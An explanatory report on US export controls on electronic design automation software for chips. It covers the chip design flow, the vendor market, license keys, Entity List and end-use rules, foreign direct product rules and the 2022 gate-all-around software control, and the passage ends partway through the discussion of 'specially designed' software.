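# Export Controls on Electronic Design Automation Software for Chips

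## What does chip design software do, and who sells it?

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software, with some special hardware, that engineers use to design, simulate and check chips. It turns a written description of what a chip should do into a drawing that a factory can make the chip from. A large processor now has tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw or check by hand, so practically every modern chip depends on these tools. Three suppliers dominate the business: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, formerly the American firm Mentor Graphics, which the German group Siemens acquired in 2017.

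That concentration has allowed the US to use the tools as an instrument of its policy toward China. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has required a government license to export software specially designed for the newest type of transistor. For about six weeks in 2025, it also required a license for most sales of design software to China. How much such controls can achieve depends on how hard it is to do without the tools, which in turn depends on what the tools do.

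### One small circuit, from code to layout

*Design Flow* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, uses free tools to take a multiply-and-add unit through the whole design process. The unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI chips contain thousands of such units, so the example is relevant to them, although it is designed for a 130-nanometer manufacturing process that is more than twenty years old.

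Design begins with register-transfer level (RTL) code, which is text in a hardware language such as Verilog. A register is a row of flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit and take on a new value when the chip's clock ticks. RTL code specifies what every register will hold after the next tick. The code for WPI's unit takes about twenty lines to multiply the inputs, keep the ten most significant of the product's 16 bits, add them to the 10-bit total and store the sum, all without referring to transistors or wires.

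Next comes simulation. A second piece of code, the testbench, feeds the simulated unit 30 pairs of pseudorandom numbers and compares each answer with one it computes separately. If the engineer had kept the wrong ten bits, every later tool would reproduce the mistake, because later checks only compare the layout with the code, not with what the engineer intended. Even this unit has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations of inputs and running total, and a real processor has too many states to test them all. Engineers therefore run millions of random tests within set limits. For critical blocks, they add formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. Verification takes up to 70% of the effort in a chip project, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

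Logic synthesis then turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a standard cell library, a catalog of small ready-made circuits usually supplied by the foundry, the factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. WPI's library, for instance, has a two-input NAND gate, with separate files for its speed and power use, its logical function and its outline on the silicon. The same gate comes in several strengths because a stronger version can drive more wires but leaks more power. The library for the 2-nanometer process of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, has tens of thousands of cells, according to Wong and colleagues. The engineer sets a clock period, and the synthesis tool searches for a combination of gates that meets it without wasting area or power. Synopsys released the first commercial synthesis tool in 1987. Without such a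 tool, engineers would have to pick billions of gates by hand. The tool can introduce bugs, so another program, the equivalence checker, proves that the netlist computes the same function as the code.

Gates take time to switch, so the netlist also has to pass static timing analysis. In WPI's run with the free tools, the clock ticks every 15 nanoseconds. Between two ticks the inputs have to pass through the multiplier and the adder and reach the register of the running total slightly before the next tick, by a margin that engineers call the setup time. For every path through the circuit the tool computes

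setup slack = latest permitted arrival − actual arrival

and a negative result means that the register may store a wrong total. If the latest permitted arrival were 14.9 nanoseconds after the tick and the signal took 16, the slack would be −1.1 nanoseconds. The engineer would then have to find a faster adder, rewrite the code or slow the clock. The mirror image of this fault is the hold violation, in which new data arrive so soon after a tick that they disturb the old data before the register has captured them. Setup slack depends on the clock frequency and hold slack does not, as the course slides in the University of Washington's *Static Timing Analysis* (2026) set out. A company can therefore still sell a chip with a setup fault as a slower chip. A chip with a hold fault fails at any speed.

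Physical design then turns the unit from a list of parts into a layout. It has five steps, which *OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on an open platform for physical design, describes as tightly coupled. Floorplanning sets the outline, the regions for large blocks such as memories, and the position of the pins. Power planning lays a grid of supply wires over the chip. If the grid is too thin, the voltage drops where many gates switch at once, and the gates there slow down or fail. Placement gives every cell a position and keeps cells that exchange many signals close together, because on advanced processes the wires cause more delay than the gates.

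Clock tree synthesis builds a branching network that brings the clock tick to all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment. Without it, one flip-flop could store its neighbor's new value instead of the old one. Routing then connects everything through a stack of metal layers, from about 10 in a cheap phone chip to 19 in a high-performance AI processor. Engineers and tools repeat these steps many times, because a bad floorplan leaves few good options for placement and a bad placement leaves no room for the wires. Most of these problems are too hard to solve exactly, as WPI notes, so the tools rely on heuristics. The quality of those heuristics presumably accounts for much of the difference between a good tool and a mediocre one.

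Once the wires are laid out, the tools can calculate their resistance and capacitance and repeat the timing analysis with those values instead of estimates. This repeat analysis is part of sign-off, the last set of checks before manufacture. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), which describes a student course that produces finished chips, lists timing, equivalence and two layout checks. Design-rule checking (DRC) compares every shape with the foundry's limits on width, spacing and density, since wires that run too close together may fuse in the factory. Layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS) derives the circuit that the drawn shapes would form and compares it with the netlist to catch missing connections and accidental shorts.

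Commercial projects add a power check for voltage drops and electromigration, the slow movement of copper under heavy current, which can break a wire after the chip has passed every test and gone into service. Checking is a large part of the work even in a tiny design. The log of WPI's run on the multiply-and-add unit lists 72 steps, of which 19 are labeled "checker" and one is synthesis.

The result is a GDSII file, which describes the geometric shapes on every layer of the chip in a format that dates from 1978. Engineers then send the file to the foundry, a step called tapeout. The foundry adjusts the shapes to compensate for optical distortion and makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer on the wafer. The first chips come back two to four months later.

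### Why mistakes cost so much

Fixing a wrong line of RTL before tapeout takes an edit and another round of simulation. Fixing it afterward may require a new set of masks. *EDA Market Primer*, the second part of the SemiAnalysis guide (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), puts the cost of a leading-edge mask set at about $40 million and that of a full second attempt at $50 million to $100 million, with a delay of 6 to 12 months. Designers can sometimes repair a logic fault for less by rewiring spare cells they have scattered over the chip, which requires new masks for only some metal layers. A deeper flaw requires the team to repeat design, verification and layout.

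Second attempts are still common. Only 14% of designs now work at the first tapeout, down from 24% two years earlier, according to Siemens figures reported by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times and cited in TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025). Siemens sells checking tools and benefits if the problem looks severe, but Wong and colleagues also say the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. These results come from companies with the best tools. A company with poor ones would find more of its bugs only after the chip was made, and each new attempt would mean paying these prices again and waiting months.

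### Digital tools, analog tools, emulators and design IP

The flow above is for digital design, where signals are ones and zeros and software can assemble the circuit from standard cells. Analog circuits handle continuous voltages, for instance in radios, sensors, power regulators and the high-speed links between chips. Engineers size and arrange their transistors individually and simulate their electrical behavior in detail, with far less automation. Cadence's Virtuoso is the standard tool for this work. Kundojjala and colleagues count more than 450 customers and no major defection on record. They attribute this to four decades of customer feedback built into the product, which better algorithms alone would not reproduce.

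Software simulation of a whole processor is very slow, so Synopsys (with ZeBu) and Cadence (with Palladium) sell emulators, which are racks of specialized hardware that reproduce the logic of a customer's unfinished chip. Wong and colleagues put their speed at around 50 megahertz, roughly a thousand times that of simulation on an ordinary computer. At that speed, a team can start Linux on the design and write drivers months before the first silicon arrives. The largest Palladium system holds a design of 48 billion gates. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation. Unlike software, which can be downloaded, an emulator has to be physically shipped across a border.

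Design IP (intellectual property) consists of ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers license instead of designing their own. A team that builds a chip around the multiply-and-add unit would probably license the memory controller, the USB port and perhaps the processor core. Only about 20% to 30% of the RTL in most large chips is new custom work, according to Wong and colleagues; the rest is reused or licensed. Arm, the British processor designer, is the best-known supplier, but the EDA vendors are also large suppliers. Synopsys has a business segment for design IP, which includes logic libraries, embedded memories, interfaces and security blocks.

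### New transistors and heavier demands on the tools

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate lets current through a channel or stops it. As channels shrink, the gate loses its grip and current leaks through a switch that should be off. In the FinFET, the standard transistor of advanced chips since the early 2010s, the channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET) the gate surrounds the channel completely, and a single transistor can have several such channels for more current. The rule that created the 2022 control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), describes this structure as key to processes of 3 nanometers and below. (Such figures are by now names for generations of technology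 and do not measure any particular part.)

The change of transistor is one of several things that make new processes harder for design tools to support. At 3 nanometers, a foundry imposes more than 25,000 design rules, by the count of Kundojjala and colleagues. The chip must also work across combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature, which engineers call corners. Sign-off, the final check before manufacturing, covered 5 to 7 corners at 28 nanometers and covers 20 to 30 or more at 3 nanometers. Newer processes let designers mix cells of different heights, and some move the power wires to the back of the chip, so the tools have more to optimize when they place and connect cells. Much of this comes with small dimensions whatever the transistor, since TSMC's 3-nanometer process still uses FinFETs. A tool vendor has to keep up with all these changes at each foundry, working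 from the process design kit (PDK), the set of files in which the foundry describes its transistors and permitted layouts. Tools for 3 nanometers therefore cost three to five times as much as tools for 28 nanometers.

### The market

In 2024 Synopsys held 31% of the world EDA market, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%, a combined 74%, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Kundojjala and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the three companies' share above 85% for 2025, based on combined revenue of around $16 billion in an $18 billion market that includes design IP. Their figures would give Cadence about 29% and Siemens 12% to 14%, nearly the same as TrendForce's. Most of the difference comes from Synopsys, which in July 2025 completed its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software. The higher estimate is therefore probably a poor measure of the three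 companies' share of chip design software alone.

Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $7.054 billion for fiscal 2025, which ended in October. China accounted for $814 million of this, or 11.5%, according to the *Segment Disclosure* section of its annual report, down from $990 million, or 16%, a year earlier. China's share fell partly because Ansys enlarged the total, but Chinese revenue without Ansys also fell, by 22%, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. The table combines these figures with TrendForce's data on shares and Cadence's Chinese revenue, and with SemiAnalysis's figures for Cadence's and Siemens EDA's total revenue.

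| Vendor | World share, 2024 | Latest annual revenue | Revenue from China | Strongest products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | 31% | $7.05 billion (fiscal 2025) | $814 million, 11.5% (fiscal 2025) | Synthesis, timing analysis, design IP |
| Cadence | 30% | $5.30 billion (2025) | $550 million, 12% (fiscal 2024) | Analog design, emulation |
| Siemens EDA | 13% | $2.2–2.5 billion (2025, estimate) | Siemens gives no separate figure | Layout checks |

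Cadence expects China to provide 12% to 13% of its revenue in 2026. The Chinese market therefore matters to both American companies but is not decisive for either. China depends much more on the three vendors than they do on China. Together they hold more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Chinese suppliers hold most of the rest.

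Overall market shares understate how concentrated the business is, because a designer needs a tool for every step and each vendor dominates different steps. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that, on advanced processes, Synopsys has about 85% of synthesis and over 90% of timing sign-off, while Siemens has more than 85% of physical verification with a single product, Calibre. Simulation is more evenly split, with Synopsys at 45% to 50% and Cadence at 40% to 45%. Siemens EDA is the smallest of the three vendors, but designers would find it very hard to do without, because the leading foundries require a clean Calibre result before they accept a design.

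The chip design software business is small compared with the chip industry it serves. Chip sales were more than $600 billion in 2024, so even the 2025 figure of $18 billion for tools and design IP together is no more than about 3% of chip sales. The software tools account for 9% to 12% of what chip companies spend on research and development. This difference in size is part of why EDA is attractive as a point of pressure, because a government that blocks the tools gives up little export revenue compared with the value of the chips that depend on them. It also means that the cost of building replacements would be modest by the chip industry's standards, though money may not be the main obstacle.

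### Licenses and keys

EDA vendors rarely sell a tool outright. Customers used to buy perpetual licenses and pay 15% to 20% a year for maintenance, and in a bad year they could skip the maintenance and keep using the old version. Between about 2005 and 2015, the vendors moved them to fixed-term licenses. The fee now includes updates, and a customer who stops paying loses access. Kundojjala and colleagues report that these time-based contracts bring in 70% to 83% of revenue at Synopsys and Cadence. Large customers sign multi-year agreements for a broad bundle of tools, often with a pool of tokens that any engineer can use for any tool. Fabless companies, which design chips but don't own factories, pay between $80,000 and $150,000 per engineer per year for tools, IP and verification.

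Annual customer retention for the core tools exceeds 95%, partly because a team that switches synthesis tools must repeat placement, routing and sign-off with the new one, and partly because engineers have spent years learning the tools they already use.

The vendor enforces the term with a license key, a code that unlocks the tool until the contract runs out, so a customer can have the software without being able to run it. Three companies, including the Chinese telecom group Huawei, downloaded Cadence software after the US government had barred unlicensed exports to them, but Cadence did not send them the keys for most of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*. License keys also help a government that wants to cut off a customer, because the tools the customer already has stop working when the term ends unless someone bypasses the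 key.

### The basic legal terms

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Each item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that determines which restrictions apply to it. The Entity List names organizations to which exports need a license because the US government has reasonable cause to believe that they act, or may act, against its national security or foreign policy interests.

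In the Cadence case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified EDA hardware under 3B991, most of the software under 3D991, and design IP under 3E991. Software for gate-all-around chips has had its own classification number, 3D006, since 2022. A Chinese chip designer may need both a software license from the vendor and a separate export license for the same tool, and the vendor must obtain the export license from BIS before delivery.

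## Which US export rules apply to chip design software?

Even if a design tool's ECCN does not require an export license, a sale can still need one because of who the customer is, what the customer will design, or a letter from BIS to the vendor about such sales. For example, a vendor can sell a simulator to a Shanghai maker of washing-machine chips without a license, but needs one to sell the same simulator to a listed weapons laboratory in that city.

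### Why the rules reach a German supplier

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover products in the United States and products of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (25% for most sales to China) and some foreign products made with US software, technology or equipment. The rules apply to these products regardless of the seller's nationality.

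Siemens EDA sells tools written largely in the United States. Calibre and other core products come from Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company, and Siemens's purchase of that company did not change the origin of the code. If a Siemens office in Munich sends Calibre to Shanghai, it is reexporting a US product and has to check the same US export rules as an exporter in Oregon.

Siemens also employs Americans. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted certain work by "US persons" that supports the development or production of advanced chips in China, and some of these restrictions apply even when the goods fall outside the EAR. To avoid US jurisdiction, Siemens would presumably have to write new tools abroad, with little US code and without American engineers.

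### Controls by item

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) begins with a digit for the product group, such as 3 for electronics, and a letter for the kind of item, such as D for software or E for technology. The US controls ordinary design software (3D991) and the related technology (3E991) only for anti-terrorism reasons. Under these classifications alone, vendors need a license to export to a few countries, such as Iran, but not to China. Software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (3D006) is controlled for national security reasons, and a vendor needs a license to send it to any customer in China.

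Item controls are the simplest for a vendor to follow, because the vendor knows what it is selling. But they do not distinguish between uses of the same item. A 3D991 synthesis tool can produce the netlist for a toy's chip or for a radar processor, and BIS relies on the other layers of control to separate the two.

### Controls by customer, and the suspended rule on affiliates

For each organization on the Entity List, BIS specifies which products need an export license and how it will judge applications. Many Chinese entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including 3D991 tools that exporters can sell to unlisted Chinese organizations without a license.

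Until 2025, a listing did not automatically extend to companies that the listed organization owned. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed chip designer could buy software for its own use. In September 2025, BIS published an interim rule to change this, known as the Affiliates Rule, but suspended it six weeks later. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned by listed entities (BIS, 2025), counting indirect and combined holdings. If two listed companies held 30% and 20% of a design house, the design house would need an export license under the rule for the same tools as its owners.

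The 50% rule is currently suspended. The suspension began on November 10, 2025, and was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through January 10, 2027. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return on January 11, 2027. Vendors therefore have a practical reason to find out now who owns their Chinese customers, including those that can still buy without an export license.

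Even during the suspension, a vendor needs an export license to sell a tool to a listed company's subsidiary if it knows that the tool will end up with the listed parent. Knowledge in these regulations includes having reason to know, and BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before it goes ahead. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added eight red flags, including two that are relevant to software vendors. One is a new customer whose managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed organization, particularly if the vendor used to supply that organization with much the same thing. The other is a new customer who asks for an item or service that the vendor had designed or modified for a customer now on the list. A design team that leaves a listed company,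 sets up under a new name and orders the same bundle of tools would raise both red flags.

### Controls by use

Some uses require an export license even when the software would not otherwise need one and the customer is not on a restricted list. The military rule for China covers the armed forces, police, intelligence services and similar customers, as well as companies whose work supports military uses. It applies only to products on a special list, but BIS added 3D991 and 3E991 to that list in 2020. A vendor therefore needs a license to export ordinary design software to an unlisted company in China if it knows that the company designs missile guidance chips.

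BIS also restricts supplies for Chinese supercomputers, mainly the chips and computers that go into them. Design software matters there chiefly because foreign-made chips for a Chinese supercomputer can come under US control if their designers used US tools.

In December 2024, BIS added the use control that applies most directly to EDA, a paragraph in section 744.23 of the EAR. Under it, a vendor needs a license to export design software if it knows that the customer will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The paragraph also covers technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software, which simulates how transistors are made and how they behave. BIS described the addition as a clarification, so in the agency's view the older text already restricted such sales.

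A logic chip is advanced-node if it has a non-planar transistor, such as a FinFET, or comes from a process of 16/14 nanometers or less. This threshold is therefore generations older than that of 3D006, and it covers the 7-nanometer chips that SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes with FinFETs. NAND flash memory is advanced-node if it has at least 128 layers, and DRAM is if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers or its density is above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter.

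Where a chip is made matters as much as its technology. This paragraph does not cover a Shanghai company that designs a 5-nanometer FinFET phone chip for production at TSMC in Taiwan, but it does cover a competitor that designs a 7-nanometer chip for SMIC. The designers' location is irrelevant, so a team in Singapore or California that prepares a chip for SMIC's advanced lines is also covered. This fits the December 2024 rule's stated purpose of limiting China's ability to produce advanced chips.

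How well the paragraph works depends on what vendors can know. Placement, routing and sign-off tools need the foundry's process design kit, and a vendor that helps set it up will usually learn which foundry and process the customer has chosen. RTL simulation doesn't reveal this, because the code may not yet be tied to any factory at that stage, so simulator vendors depend much more on what customers tell them.

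### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also notify a company by letter that certain sales need an export license because of the risk of, for example, a military end use. The letter binds the company that receives it, and the requirement can begin the day it arrives. BIS doesn't have to publish the text or invite comments. It used such letters to impose the temporary restriction on EDA sales to China that began in May 2025.

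This makes letters the fastest of the controls and the hardest for outsiders to study. In June 2025, for example, the letters required an export license to sell a 3D991 tool to a Chinese designer of 28-nanometer chips, although the published regulations did not.

### License keys

The December 2024 rule also covers license keys, so that new restrictions reach customers who already have the software installed. A key now has the same classification as the software it unlocks, and a vendor that needs an export license for the software also needs one for the key. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) interprets the rule to mean that a vendor exports the software again each time it provides a key.

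Suppose a Chinese chip design company takes out a three-year software license in January 2025, with a new key each January, and BIS adds the company to the Entity List in June 2026. The original sale needed no export license, but the January 2027 key does, even though the software has been on the customer's computers for two years. The provision does not disable the January 2026 key, which works until it expires. The restriction therefore takes effect gradually, and faster if the vendor issues shorter keys.

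BIS cited design tools as a reason for the provision on software keys because they are important to developing and producing advanced chips. The provision took effect immediately, on December 2, 2024, while companies had until the end of that month to comply with many of the equipment provisions. A BIS export license for the software also covers its keys until the license expires, unless the license terms exclude them. The license does not cover upgrades.

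The provision does not cover keys that switch on dormant functions in an installed product. BIS has separate policies for those keys, and a new function can change the product's classification. For example, a key that activated gate-all-around features in an ordinary tool would give the customer the kind of software described in 3D006.

The rules are harder to apply to software that the customer never receives. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS has historically held that no export occurs when foreigners remotely use software hosted on a company's US server, so long as they can't download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. On that view, a Chinese engineer could use a 3D991 tool, or even a 3D006 tool, hosted in an American data center without an export occurring.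 An "is informed" letter or the restrictions on US persons might still stop the vendor in a particular case. The alert describes the November 2026 rule as materially narrowing BIS's old position, but the narrowing it sets out concerns rented computing power in data centers.

### How design software brings foreign chips under US control

The rules described so far apply to the design software itself. The US also uses the foreign direct product rules to control products that other people make with that software.

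The standard example is Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019, cutting it off from American suppliers that had no export license. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, kept designing processors, and TSMC kept making them. The chips fell outside the EAR because they were made in Taiwan and contained too little US content.

In May 2020, BIS changed the basis of control from a product's US content to the US tools used to design or make it. The new rule covered designs that Huawei or HiSilicon had produced with listed US software and chips that a foreign factory made from Huawei's designs with listed US equipment. HiSilicon used American design software and TSMC used American machines, as practically everyone in the industry did. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed, so in August 2020 BIS dropped the requirement that the design be Huawei's. TSMC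 stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

In its present form, the Huawei rule works in three steps:

1. The product has to have the right kind of US origin in its history. A foreign-made chip qualifies if it is the "direct product" of software or technology from a list of ECCNs, which includes 3D991 and 3E991. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of US software or technology on the list.
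2. The chip has to be connected with Huawei. The producer must know, or have reason to know, that it will go into something Huawei makes or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the deal.
3. If both conditions hold, the chip is subject to the EAR, although neither the factory nor the customer is American. Huawei's entry on the list then means that the factory needs an export license to deliver it.

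Software classified under 3D991 is so common that an ordinary Chinese company can buy it without an export license, but using it is enough to bring a foreign-made chip under US jurisdiction.

It is debatable whether using design software is enough on its own to bring a finished chip under the rule. A direct product is the immediate result of using the software, which for a design tool is most naturally the layout file. The finished chip is less obviously an immediate result, because a factory has to make it using its own machines and know-how. In practice this seldom has to be settled, because the factory's equipment provides a separate ground for applying the rule. BIS concluded from supply chain data that one can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying US tool. The agency drew this presumption for a rule on chipmaking equipment that contains chips, but the facts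 about factories are the same for Huawei's processors.

Replacing American EDA would not be enough for China to escape the rule. A design that HiSilicon produced entirely with Chinese tools would no longer be the direct product of American software, but the rule would still cover the chip if TSMC made it with American machines. To avoid both grounds, Huawei needs non-American design tools and a factory without equipment that counts as American, or a factory that disregards US law.

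Practically every advanced chip passes the first step, so the second step determines which ones a foreign direct product rule covers. BIS aims each rule at particular combinations of products, destinations, users and uses. In October 2022 it added one rule for advanced computing chips and another for supercomputers, and the lists of software and technology in both now include 3D991 and 3E991. The two rules it added in December 2024 deal with chipmaking equipment.

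The US can also control the export of chip designs from China. A layout for an AI chip counts as technology, and a related provision in section 744.23 restricts its transfer to a foreign factory. BIS said the provision was intended for cases where a company in China sends its designs to a logic foundry in a third country to have advanced AI chips made. A Chinese company may therefore need a US export license to send its own engineers' work from Shanghai to Taiwan.

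### The November 2026 rule

The newest chip rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Its summary lists four changes, none of which controls design software. They are controls on overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries, wider export license requirements for AI chips, tighter conditions for foundries and chip packagers, and the formal repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports that BIS had never enforced.

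The change for foundries still affects chip designers. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required a foundry that makes an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip is an AI chip for data centers, in the controlled class 3A090.a, unless the foundry can show otherwise. The presumption is easiest to rebut when BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". For other designers' chips, the foundry or the packaging company needs another way to rebut it.

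The November rule removes some of those ways, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS aimed the change at designers in places that AI chips can't be exported to without a license. The same rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to those places, with an exception for companies with American parents.

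A Chinese firm could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, present it as an independent designer and have an advanced chip made and packaged under its name. To prevent this, the US has sharply cut back a fast track that packagers had used for orders from third-country designers, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. The article also describes effects on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean packaging companies.

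Even after a company lawfully obtains all its design software and finishes a chip's layout, the foundry may not be able to deliver the chip without an export license.

### One tool, four customers

Suppose an American vendor sells a placement and routing tool, classified as 3D991, and a separate add-on for gate-all-around processes, classified as 3D006. If no "is informed" letter covers these sales, the requirements for four customers in December 2026 would be roughly as follows.

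| Customer | Ordinary edition | Gate-all-around add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of 28-nanometer chips in Shanghai | No export license | Export license |
| Gate-all-around designer in Shanghai | Export license if the chip will be made in China | Export license |
| Listed military university | Export license | Export license |
| Chinese firm's office in Singapore | Usually no export license | Probably an export license |

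The 28-nanometer designer can buy the ordinary edition if it is not on a US restricted-party list and does no military work, because its chips use planar transistors and a process well above the 16/14-nanometer limit. This also depends on what the vendor knows about the design. If the designer tells the vendor that its next product is a FinFET chip that SMIC will make, the vendor needs an export license to issue the next software key.

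For the gate-all-around designer, the add-on needs an export license even if TSMC will make the chip, because 3D006 controls the software itself, regardless of the factory. The designer could buy the ordinary edition freely, since the December 2024 paragraph doesn't apply when the chip is made in Taiwan, but that edition would be of limited use for laying out this chip.

The National University of Defense Technology, the customer at the center of the Cadence case, has been on the Entity List since 2015. The university needs an export license for everything, even software for designing a student project on a 130-nanometer process, and BIS would very probably refuse. It could not avoid this requirement by ordering through a company it controls, because the vendor would need a license as soon as it had reason to know that the university would use the tool.

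The Singapore office is the hardest case, since the answer depends on facts that the address doesn't show. If the parent firm is unlisted and the office is designing a 12-nanometer chip, the ordinary edition needs an export license if SMIC will make the chip, but not if TSMC will. If the parent is on the Entity List, the vendor has to find out whether the office is a branch or a separate subsidiary. A branch that is legally part of the parent shares its restrictions now. A separate subsidiary does not automatically share them while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, but would from January 11, 2027, if the suspension ends and listed entities own at least half of it. If the office designs an advanced logic chip, the foundry will also ask about the Chinese parent, whatever the vendor concluded about the software.

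## What did the 2022 control on gate-all-around design software cover?

The US added ECCN 3D006 to its control list in 2022, when gate-all-around chips had barely reached the market. It took the control's wording from an international agreement.

### From an international list to US law

The control began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use products to control. Its members include Russia but not China, and they decide by consensus. In December 2021 they created item 3.D.6 for this software, with three technical notes and a new definition of the gate-all-around transistor, according to a summary of changes from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2021). Such decisions have no legal force in a country until its government writes them into its own rules.

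The US issued its control on gate-all-around design software on August 15, 2022. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. BIS decided that the software and three other new Wassenaar items met this standard. The other three were gallium oxide and diamond, two materials for chips that work at high voltages and temperatures, and a combustion technique for gas turbines. BIS published these four controls ahead of the rest of the Wassenaar package. In *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022), BIS argued that gate-all-around chips have military uses because they are faster, use less energy and tolerate radiation better, which would help defense and communications satellites.

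Three of the four controls took effect immediately. The software control started on October 14 because BIS's technical advisory committees had recommended letting industry comment on it first. The comment period closed on September 14, which left BIS 30 days to act on the comments. BIS also allowed another month for shipments that were already on a dock or aboard a carrier on October 14, a standard clause that probably helped few sellers of downloadable software.

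The rule also affected foreign investment. Software that BIS controls under section 1758 counts as a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies. A foreign investor in a company that develops such software may therefore have to notify the committee and wait 30 days before closing the deal, according to the law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch. Without this requirement, a Chinese fund that could not buy the software might have bought a stake in a startup developing it.

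### What the text covers

3D006 covers software "specially designed" for developing integrated circuits with any gate-all-around structure, provided the software is also specially designed either to take a design from RTL code to a GDSII layout (or an equivalent format) or to optimize "power or timing rules".

BIS defined a gate-all-around transistor broadly, as a device with one or more channels and a common gate that surrounds them all and controls their current. The definition includes transistors with flat channels (nanosheets) and thin ones (nanowires). Because the entry refers to "any" such structure, it applies regardless of the transistors' size or the chip's purpose.

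The digital flow described earlier takes a design from RTL to GDSII, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counts power optimization as part of it. The alternative condition, on power and timing, can cover a separate tool that makes a chip faster or reduces its power use without drawing its layout. This condition is loosely worded because it refers to optimizing power or timing rules, but engineers optimize power and timing themselves, within the limits the rules set.

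Much design software probably falls outside both alternatives. A simulator that runs RTL code before anyone has chosen a factory doesn't produce a layout or optimize power. An analog tool starts from individual transistors and has no RTL to implement, although a feature that sizes gate-all-around transistors to save power might count as power optimization. Layout checkers such as Calibre could be argued either way, because they belong to the flow but only find errors in layouts that other tools have made. Emulators are hardware, so a software entry doesn't cover them.

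For software that meets the conditions, the license requirement applies to every country marked in a particular national security column of BIS's country chart. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Implements Additional Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022) noted that China is one of many such countries. Japan and most NATO members are not marked. For some other partner countries, the vendor may be able to use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces the license with conditions such as a written statement from the recipient. China is not eligible for that exception.

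The control applies whether or not the vendor supplies the tool with a foundry's process design kit (PDK). BIS had a practical reason to specify this, because a layout tool gets most of its information about a particular transistor from the PDK. If a tool counted as gate-all-around software only when supplied with the PDK, a vendor could send the tool from California, the foundry could send the PDK from South Korea, and neither export would fall under 3D006.

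### How much software is "specially designed"?

BIS admitted that this requirement could be difficult to apply. Vendors sell modules with particular capabilities rather than a separate tool for each type of chip. Outsiders may not be able to tell which capabilities are meant for gate-all-around designs, because that information is often proprietary. The agency therefore asked industry which features are particularly suited to these designs. It suggested considering areas such as synthesis, placement and routing, clock trees, heat, signal integrity and the handling of many operating conditions at once. One of its examples was a highly efficient automatic router.

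In response, the companies mostly asked how the general definition of "specially designed" in the EAR would apply to their tools, judging by Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022). That definition has two stages, which export lawyers call catch and release. The first catches software whose development gave it the properties responsible for the functions in the control list entry. The second releases some of that software. Paragraph (b)(3) releases software with the same function and performance as software already in production for use with uncontrolled products, and paragraph (b)(4) releases software developed for use with both controlled and uncontrolled products.

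Synopsys asked BIS to confirm that design software could be released under these two paragraphs. In a joint filing, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked what they called a "binary and threshold question" about how the definition applied to software common to gate-all-around and other chips, and to software that is not.

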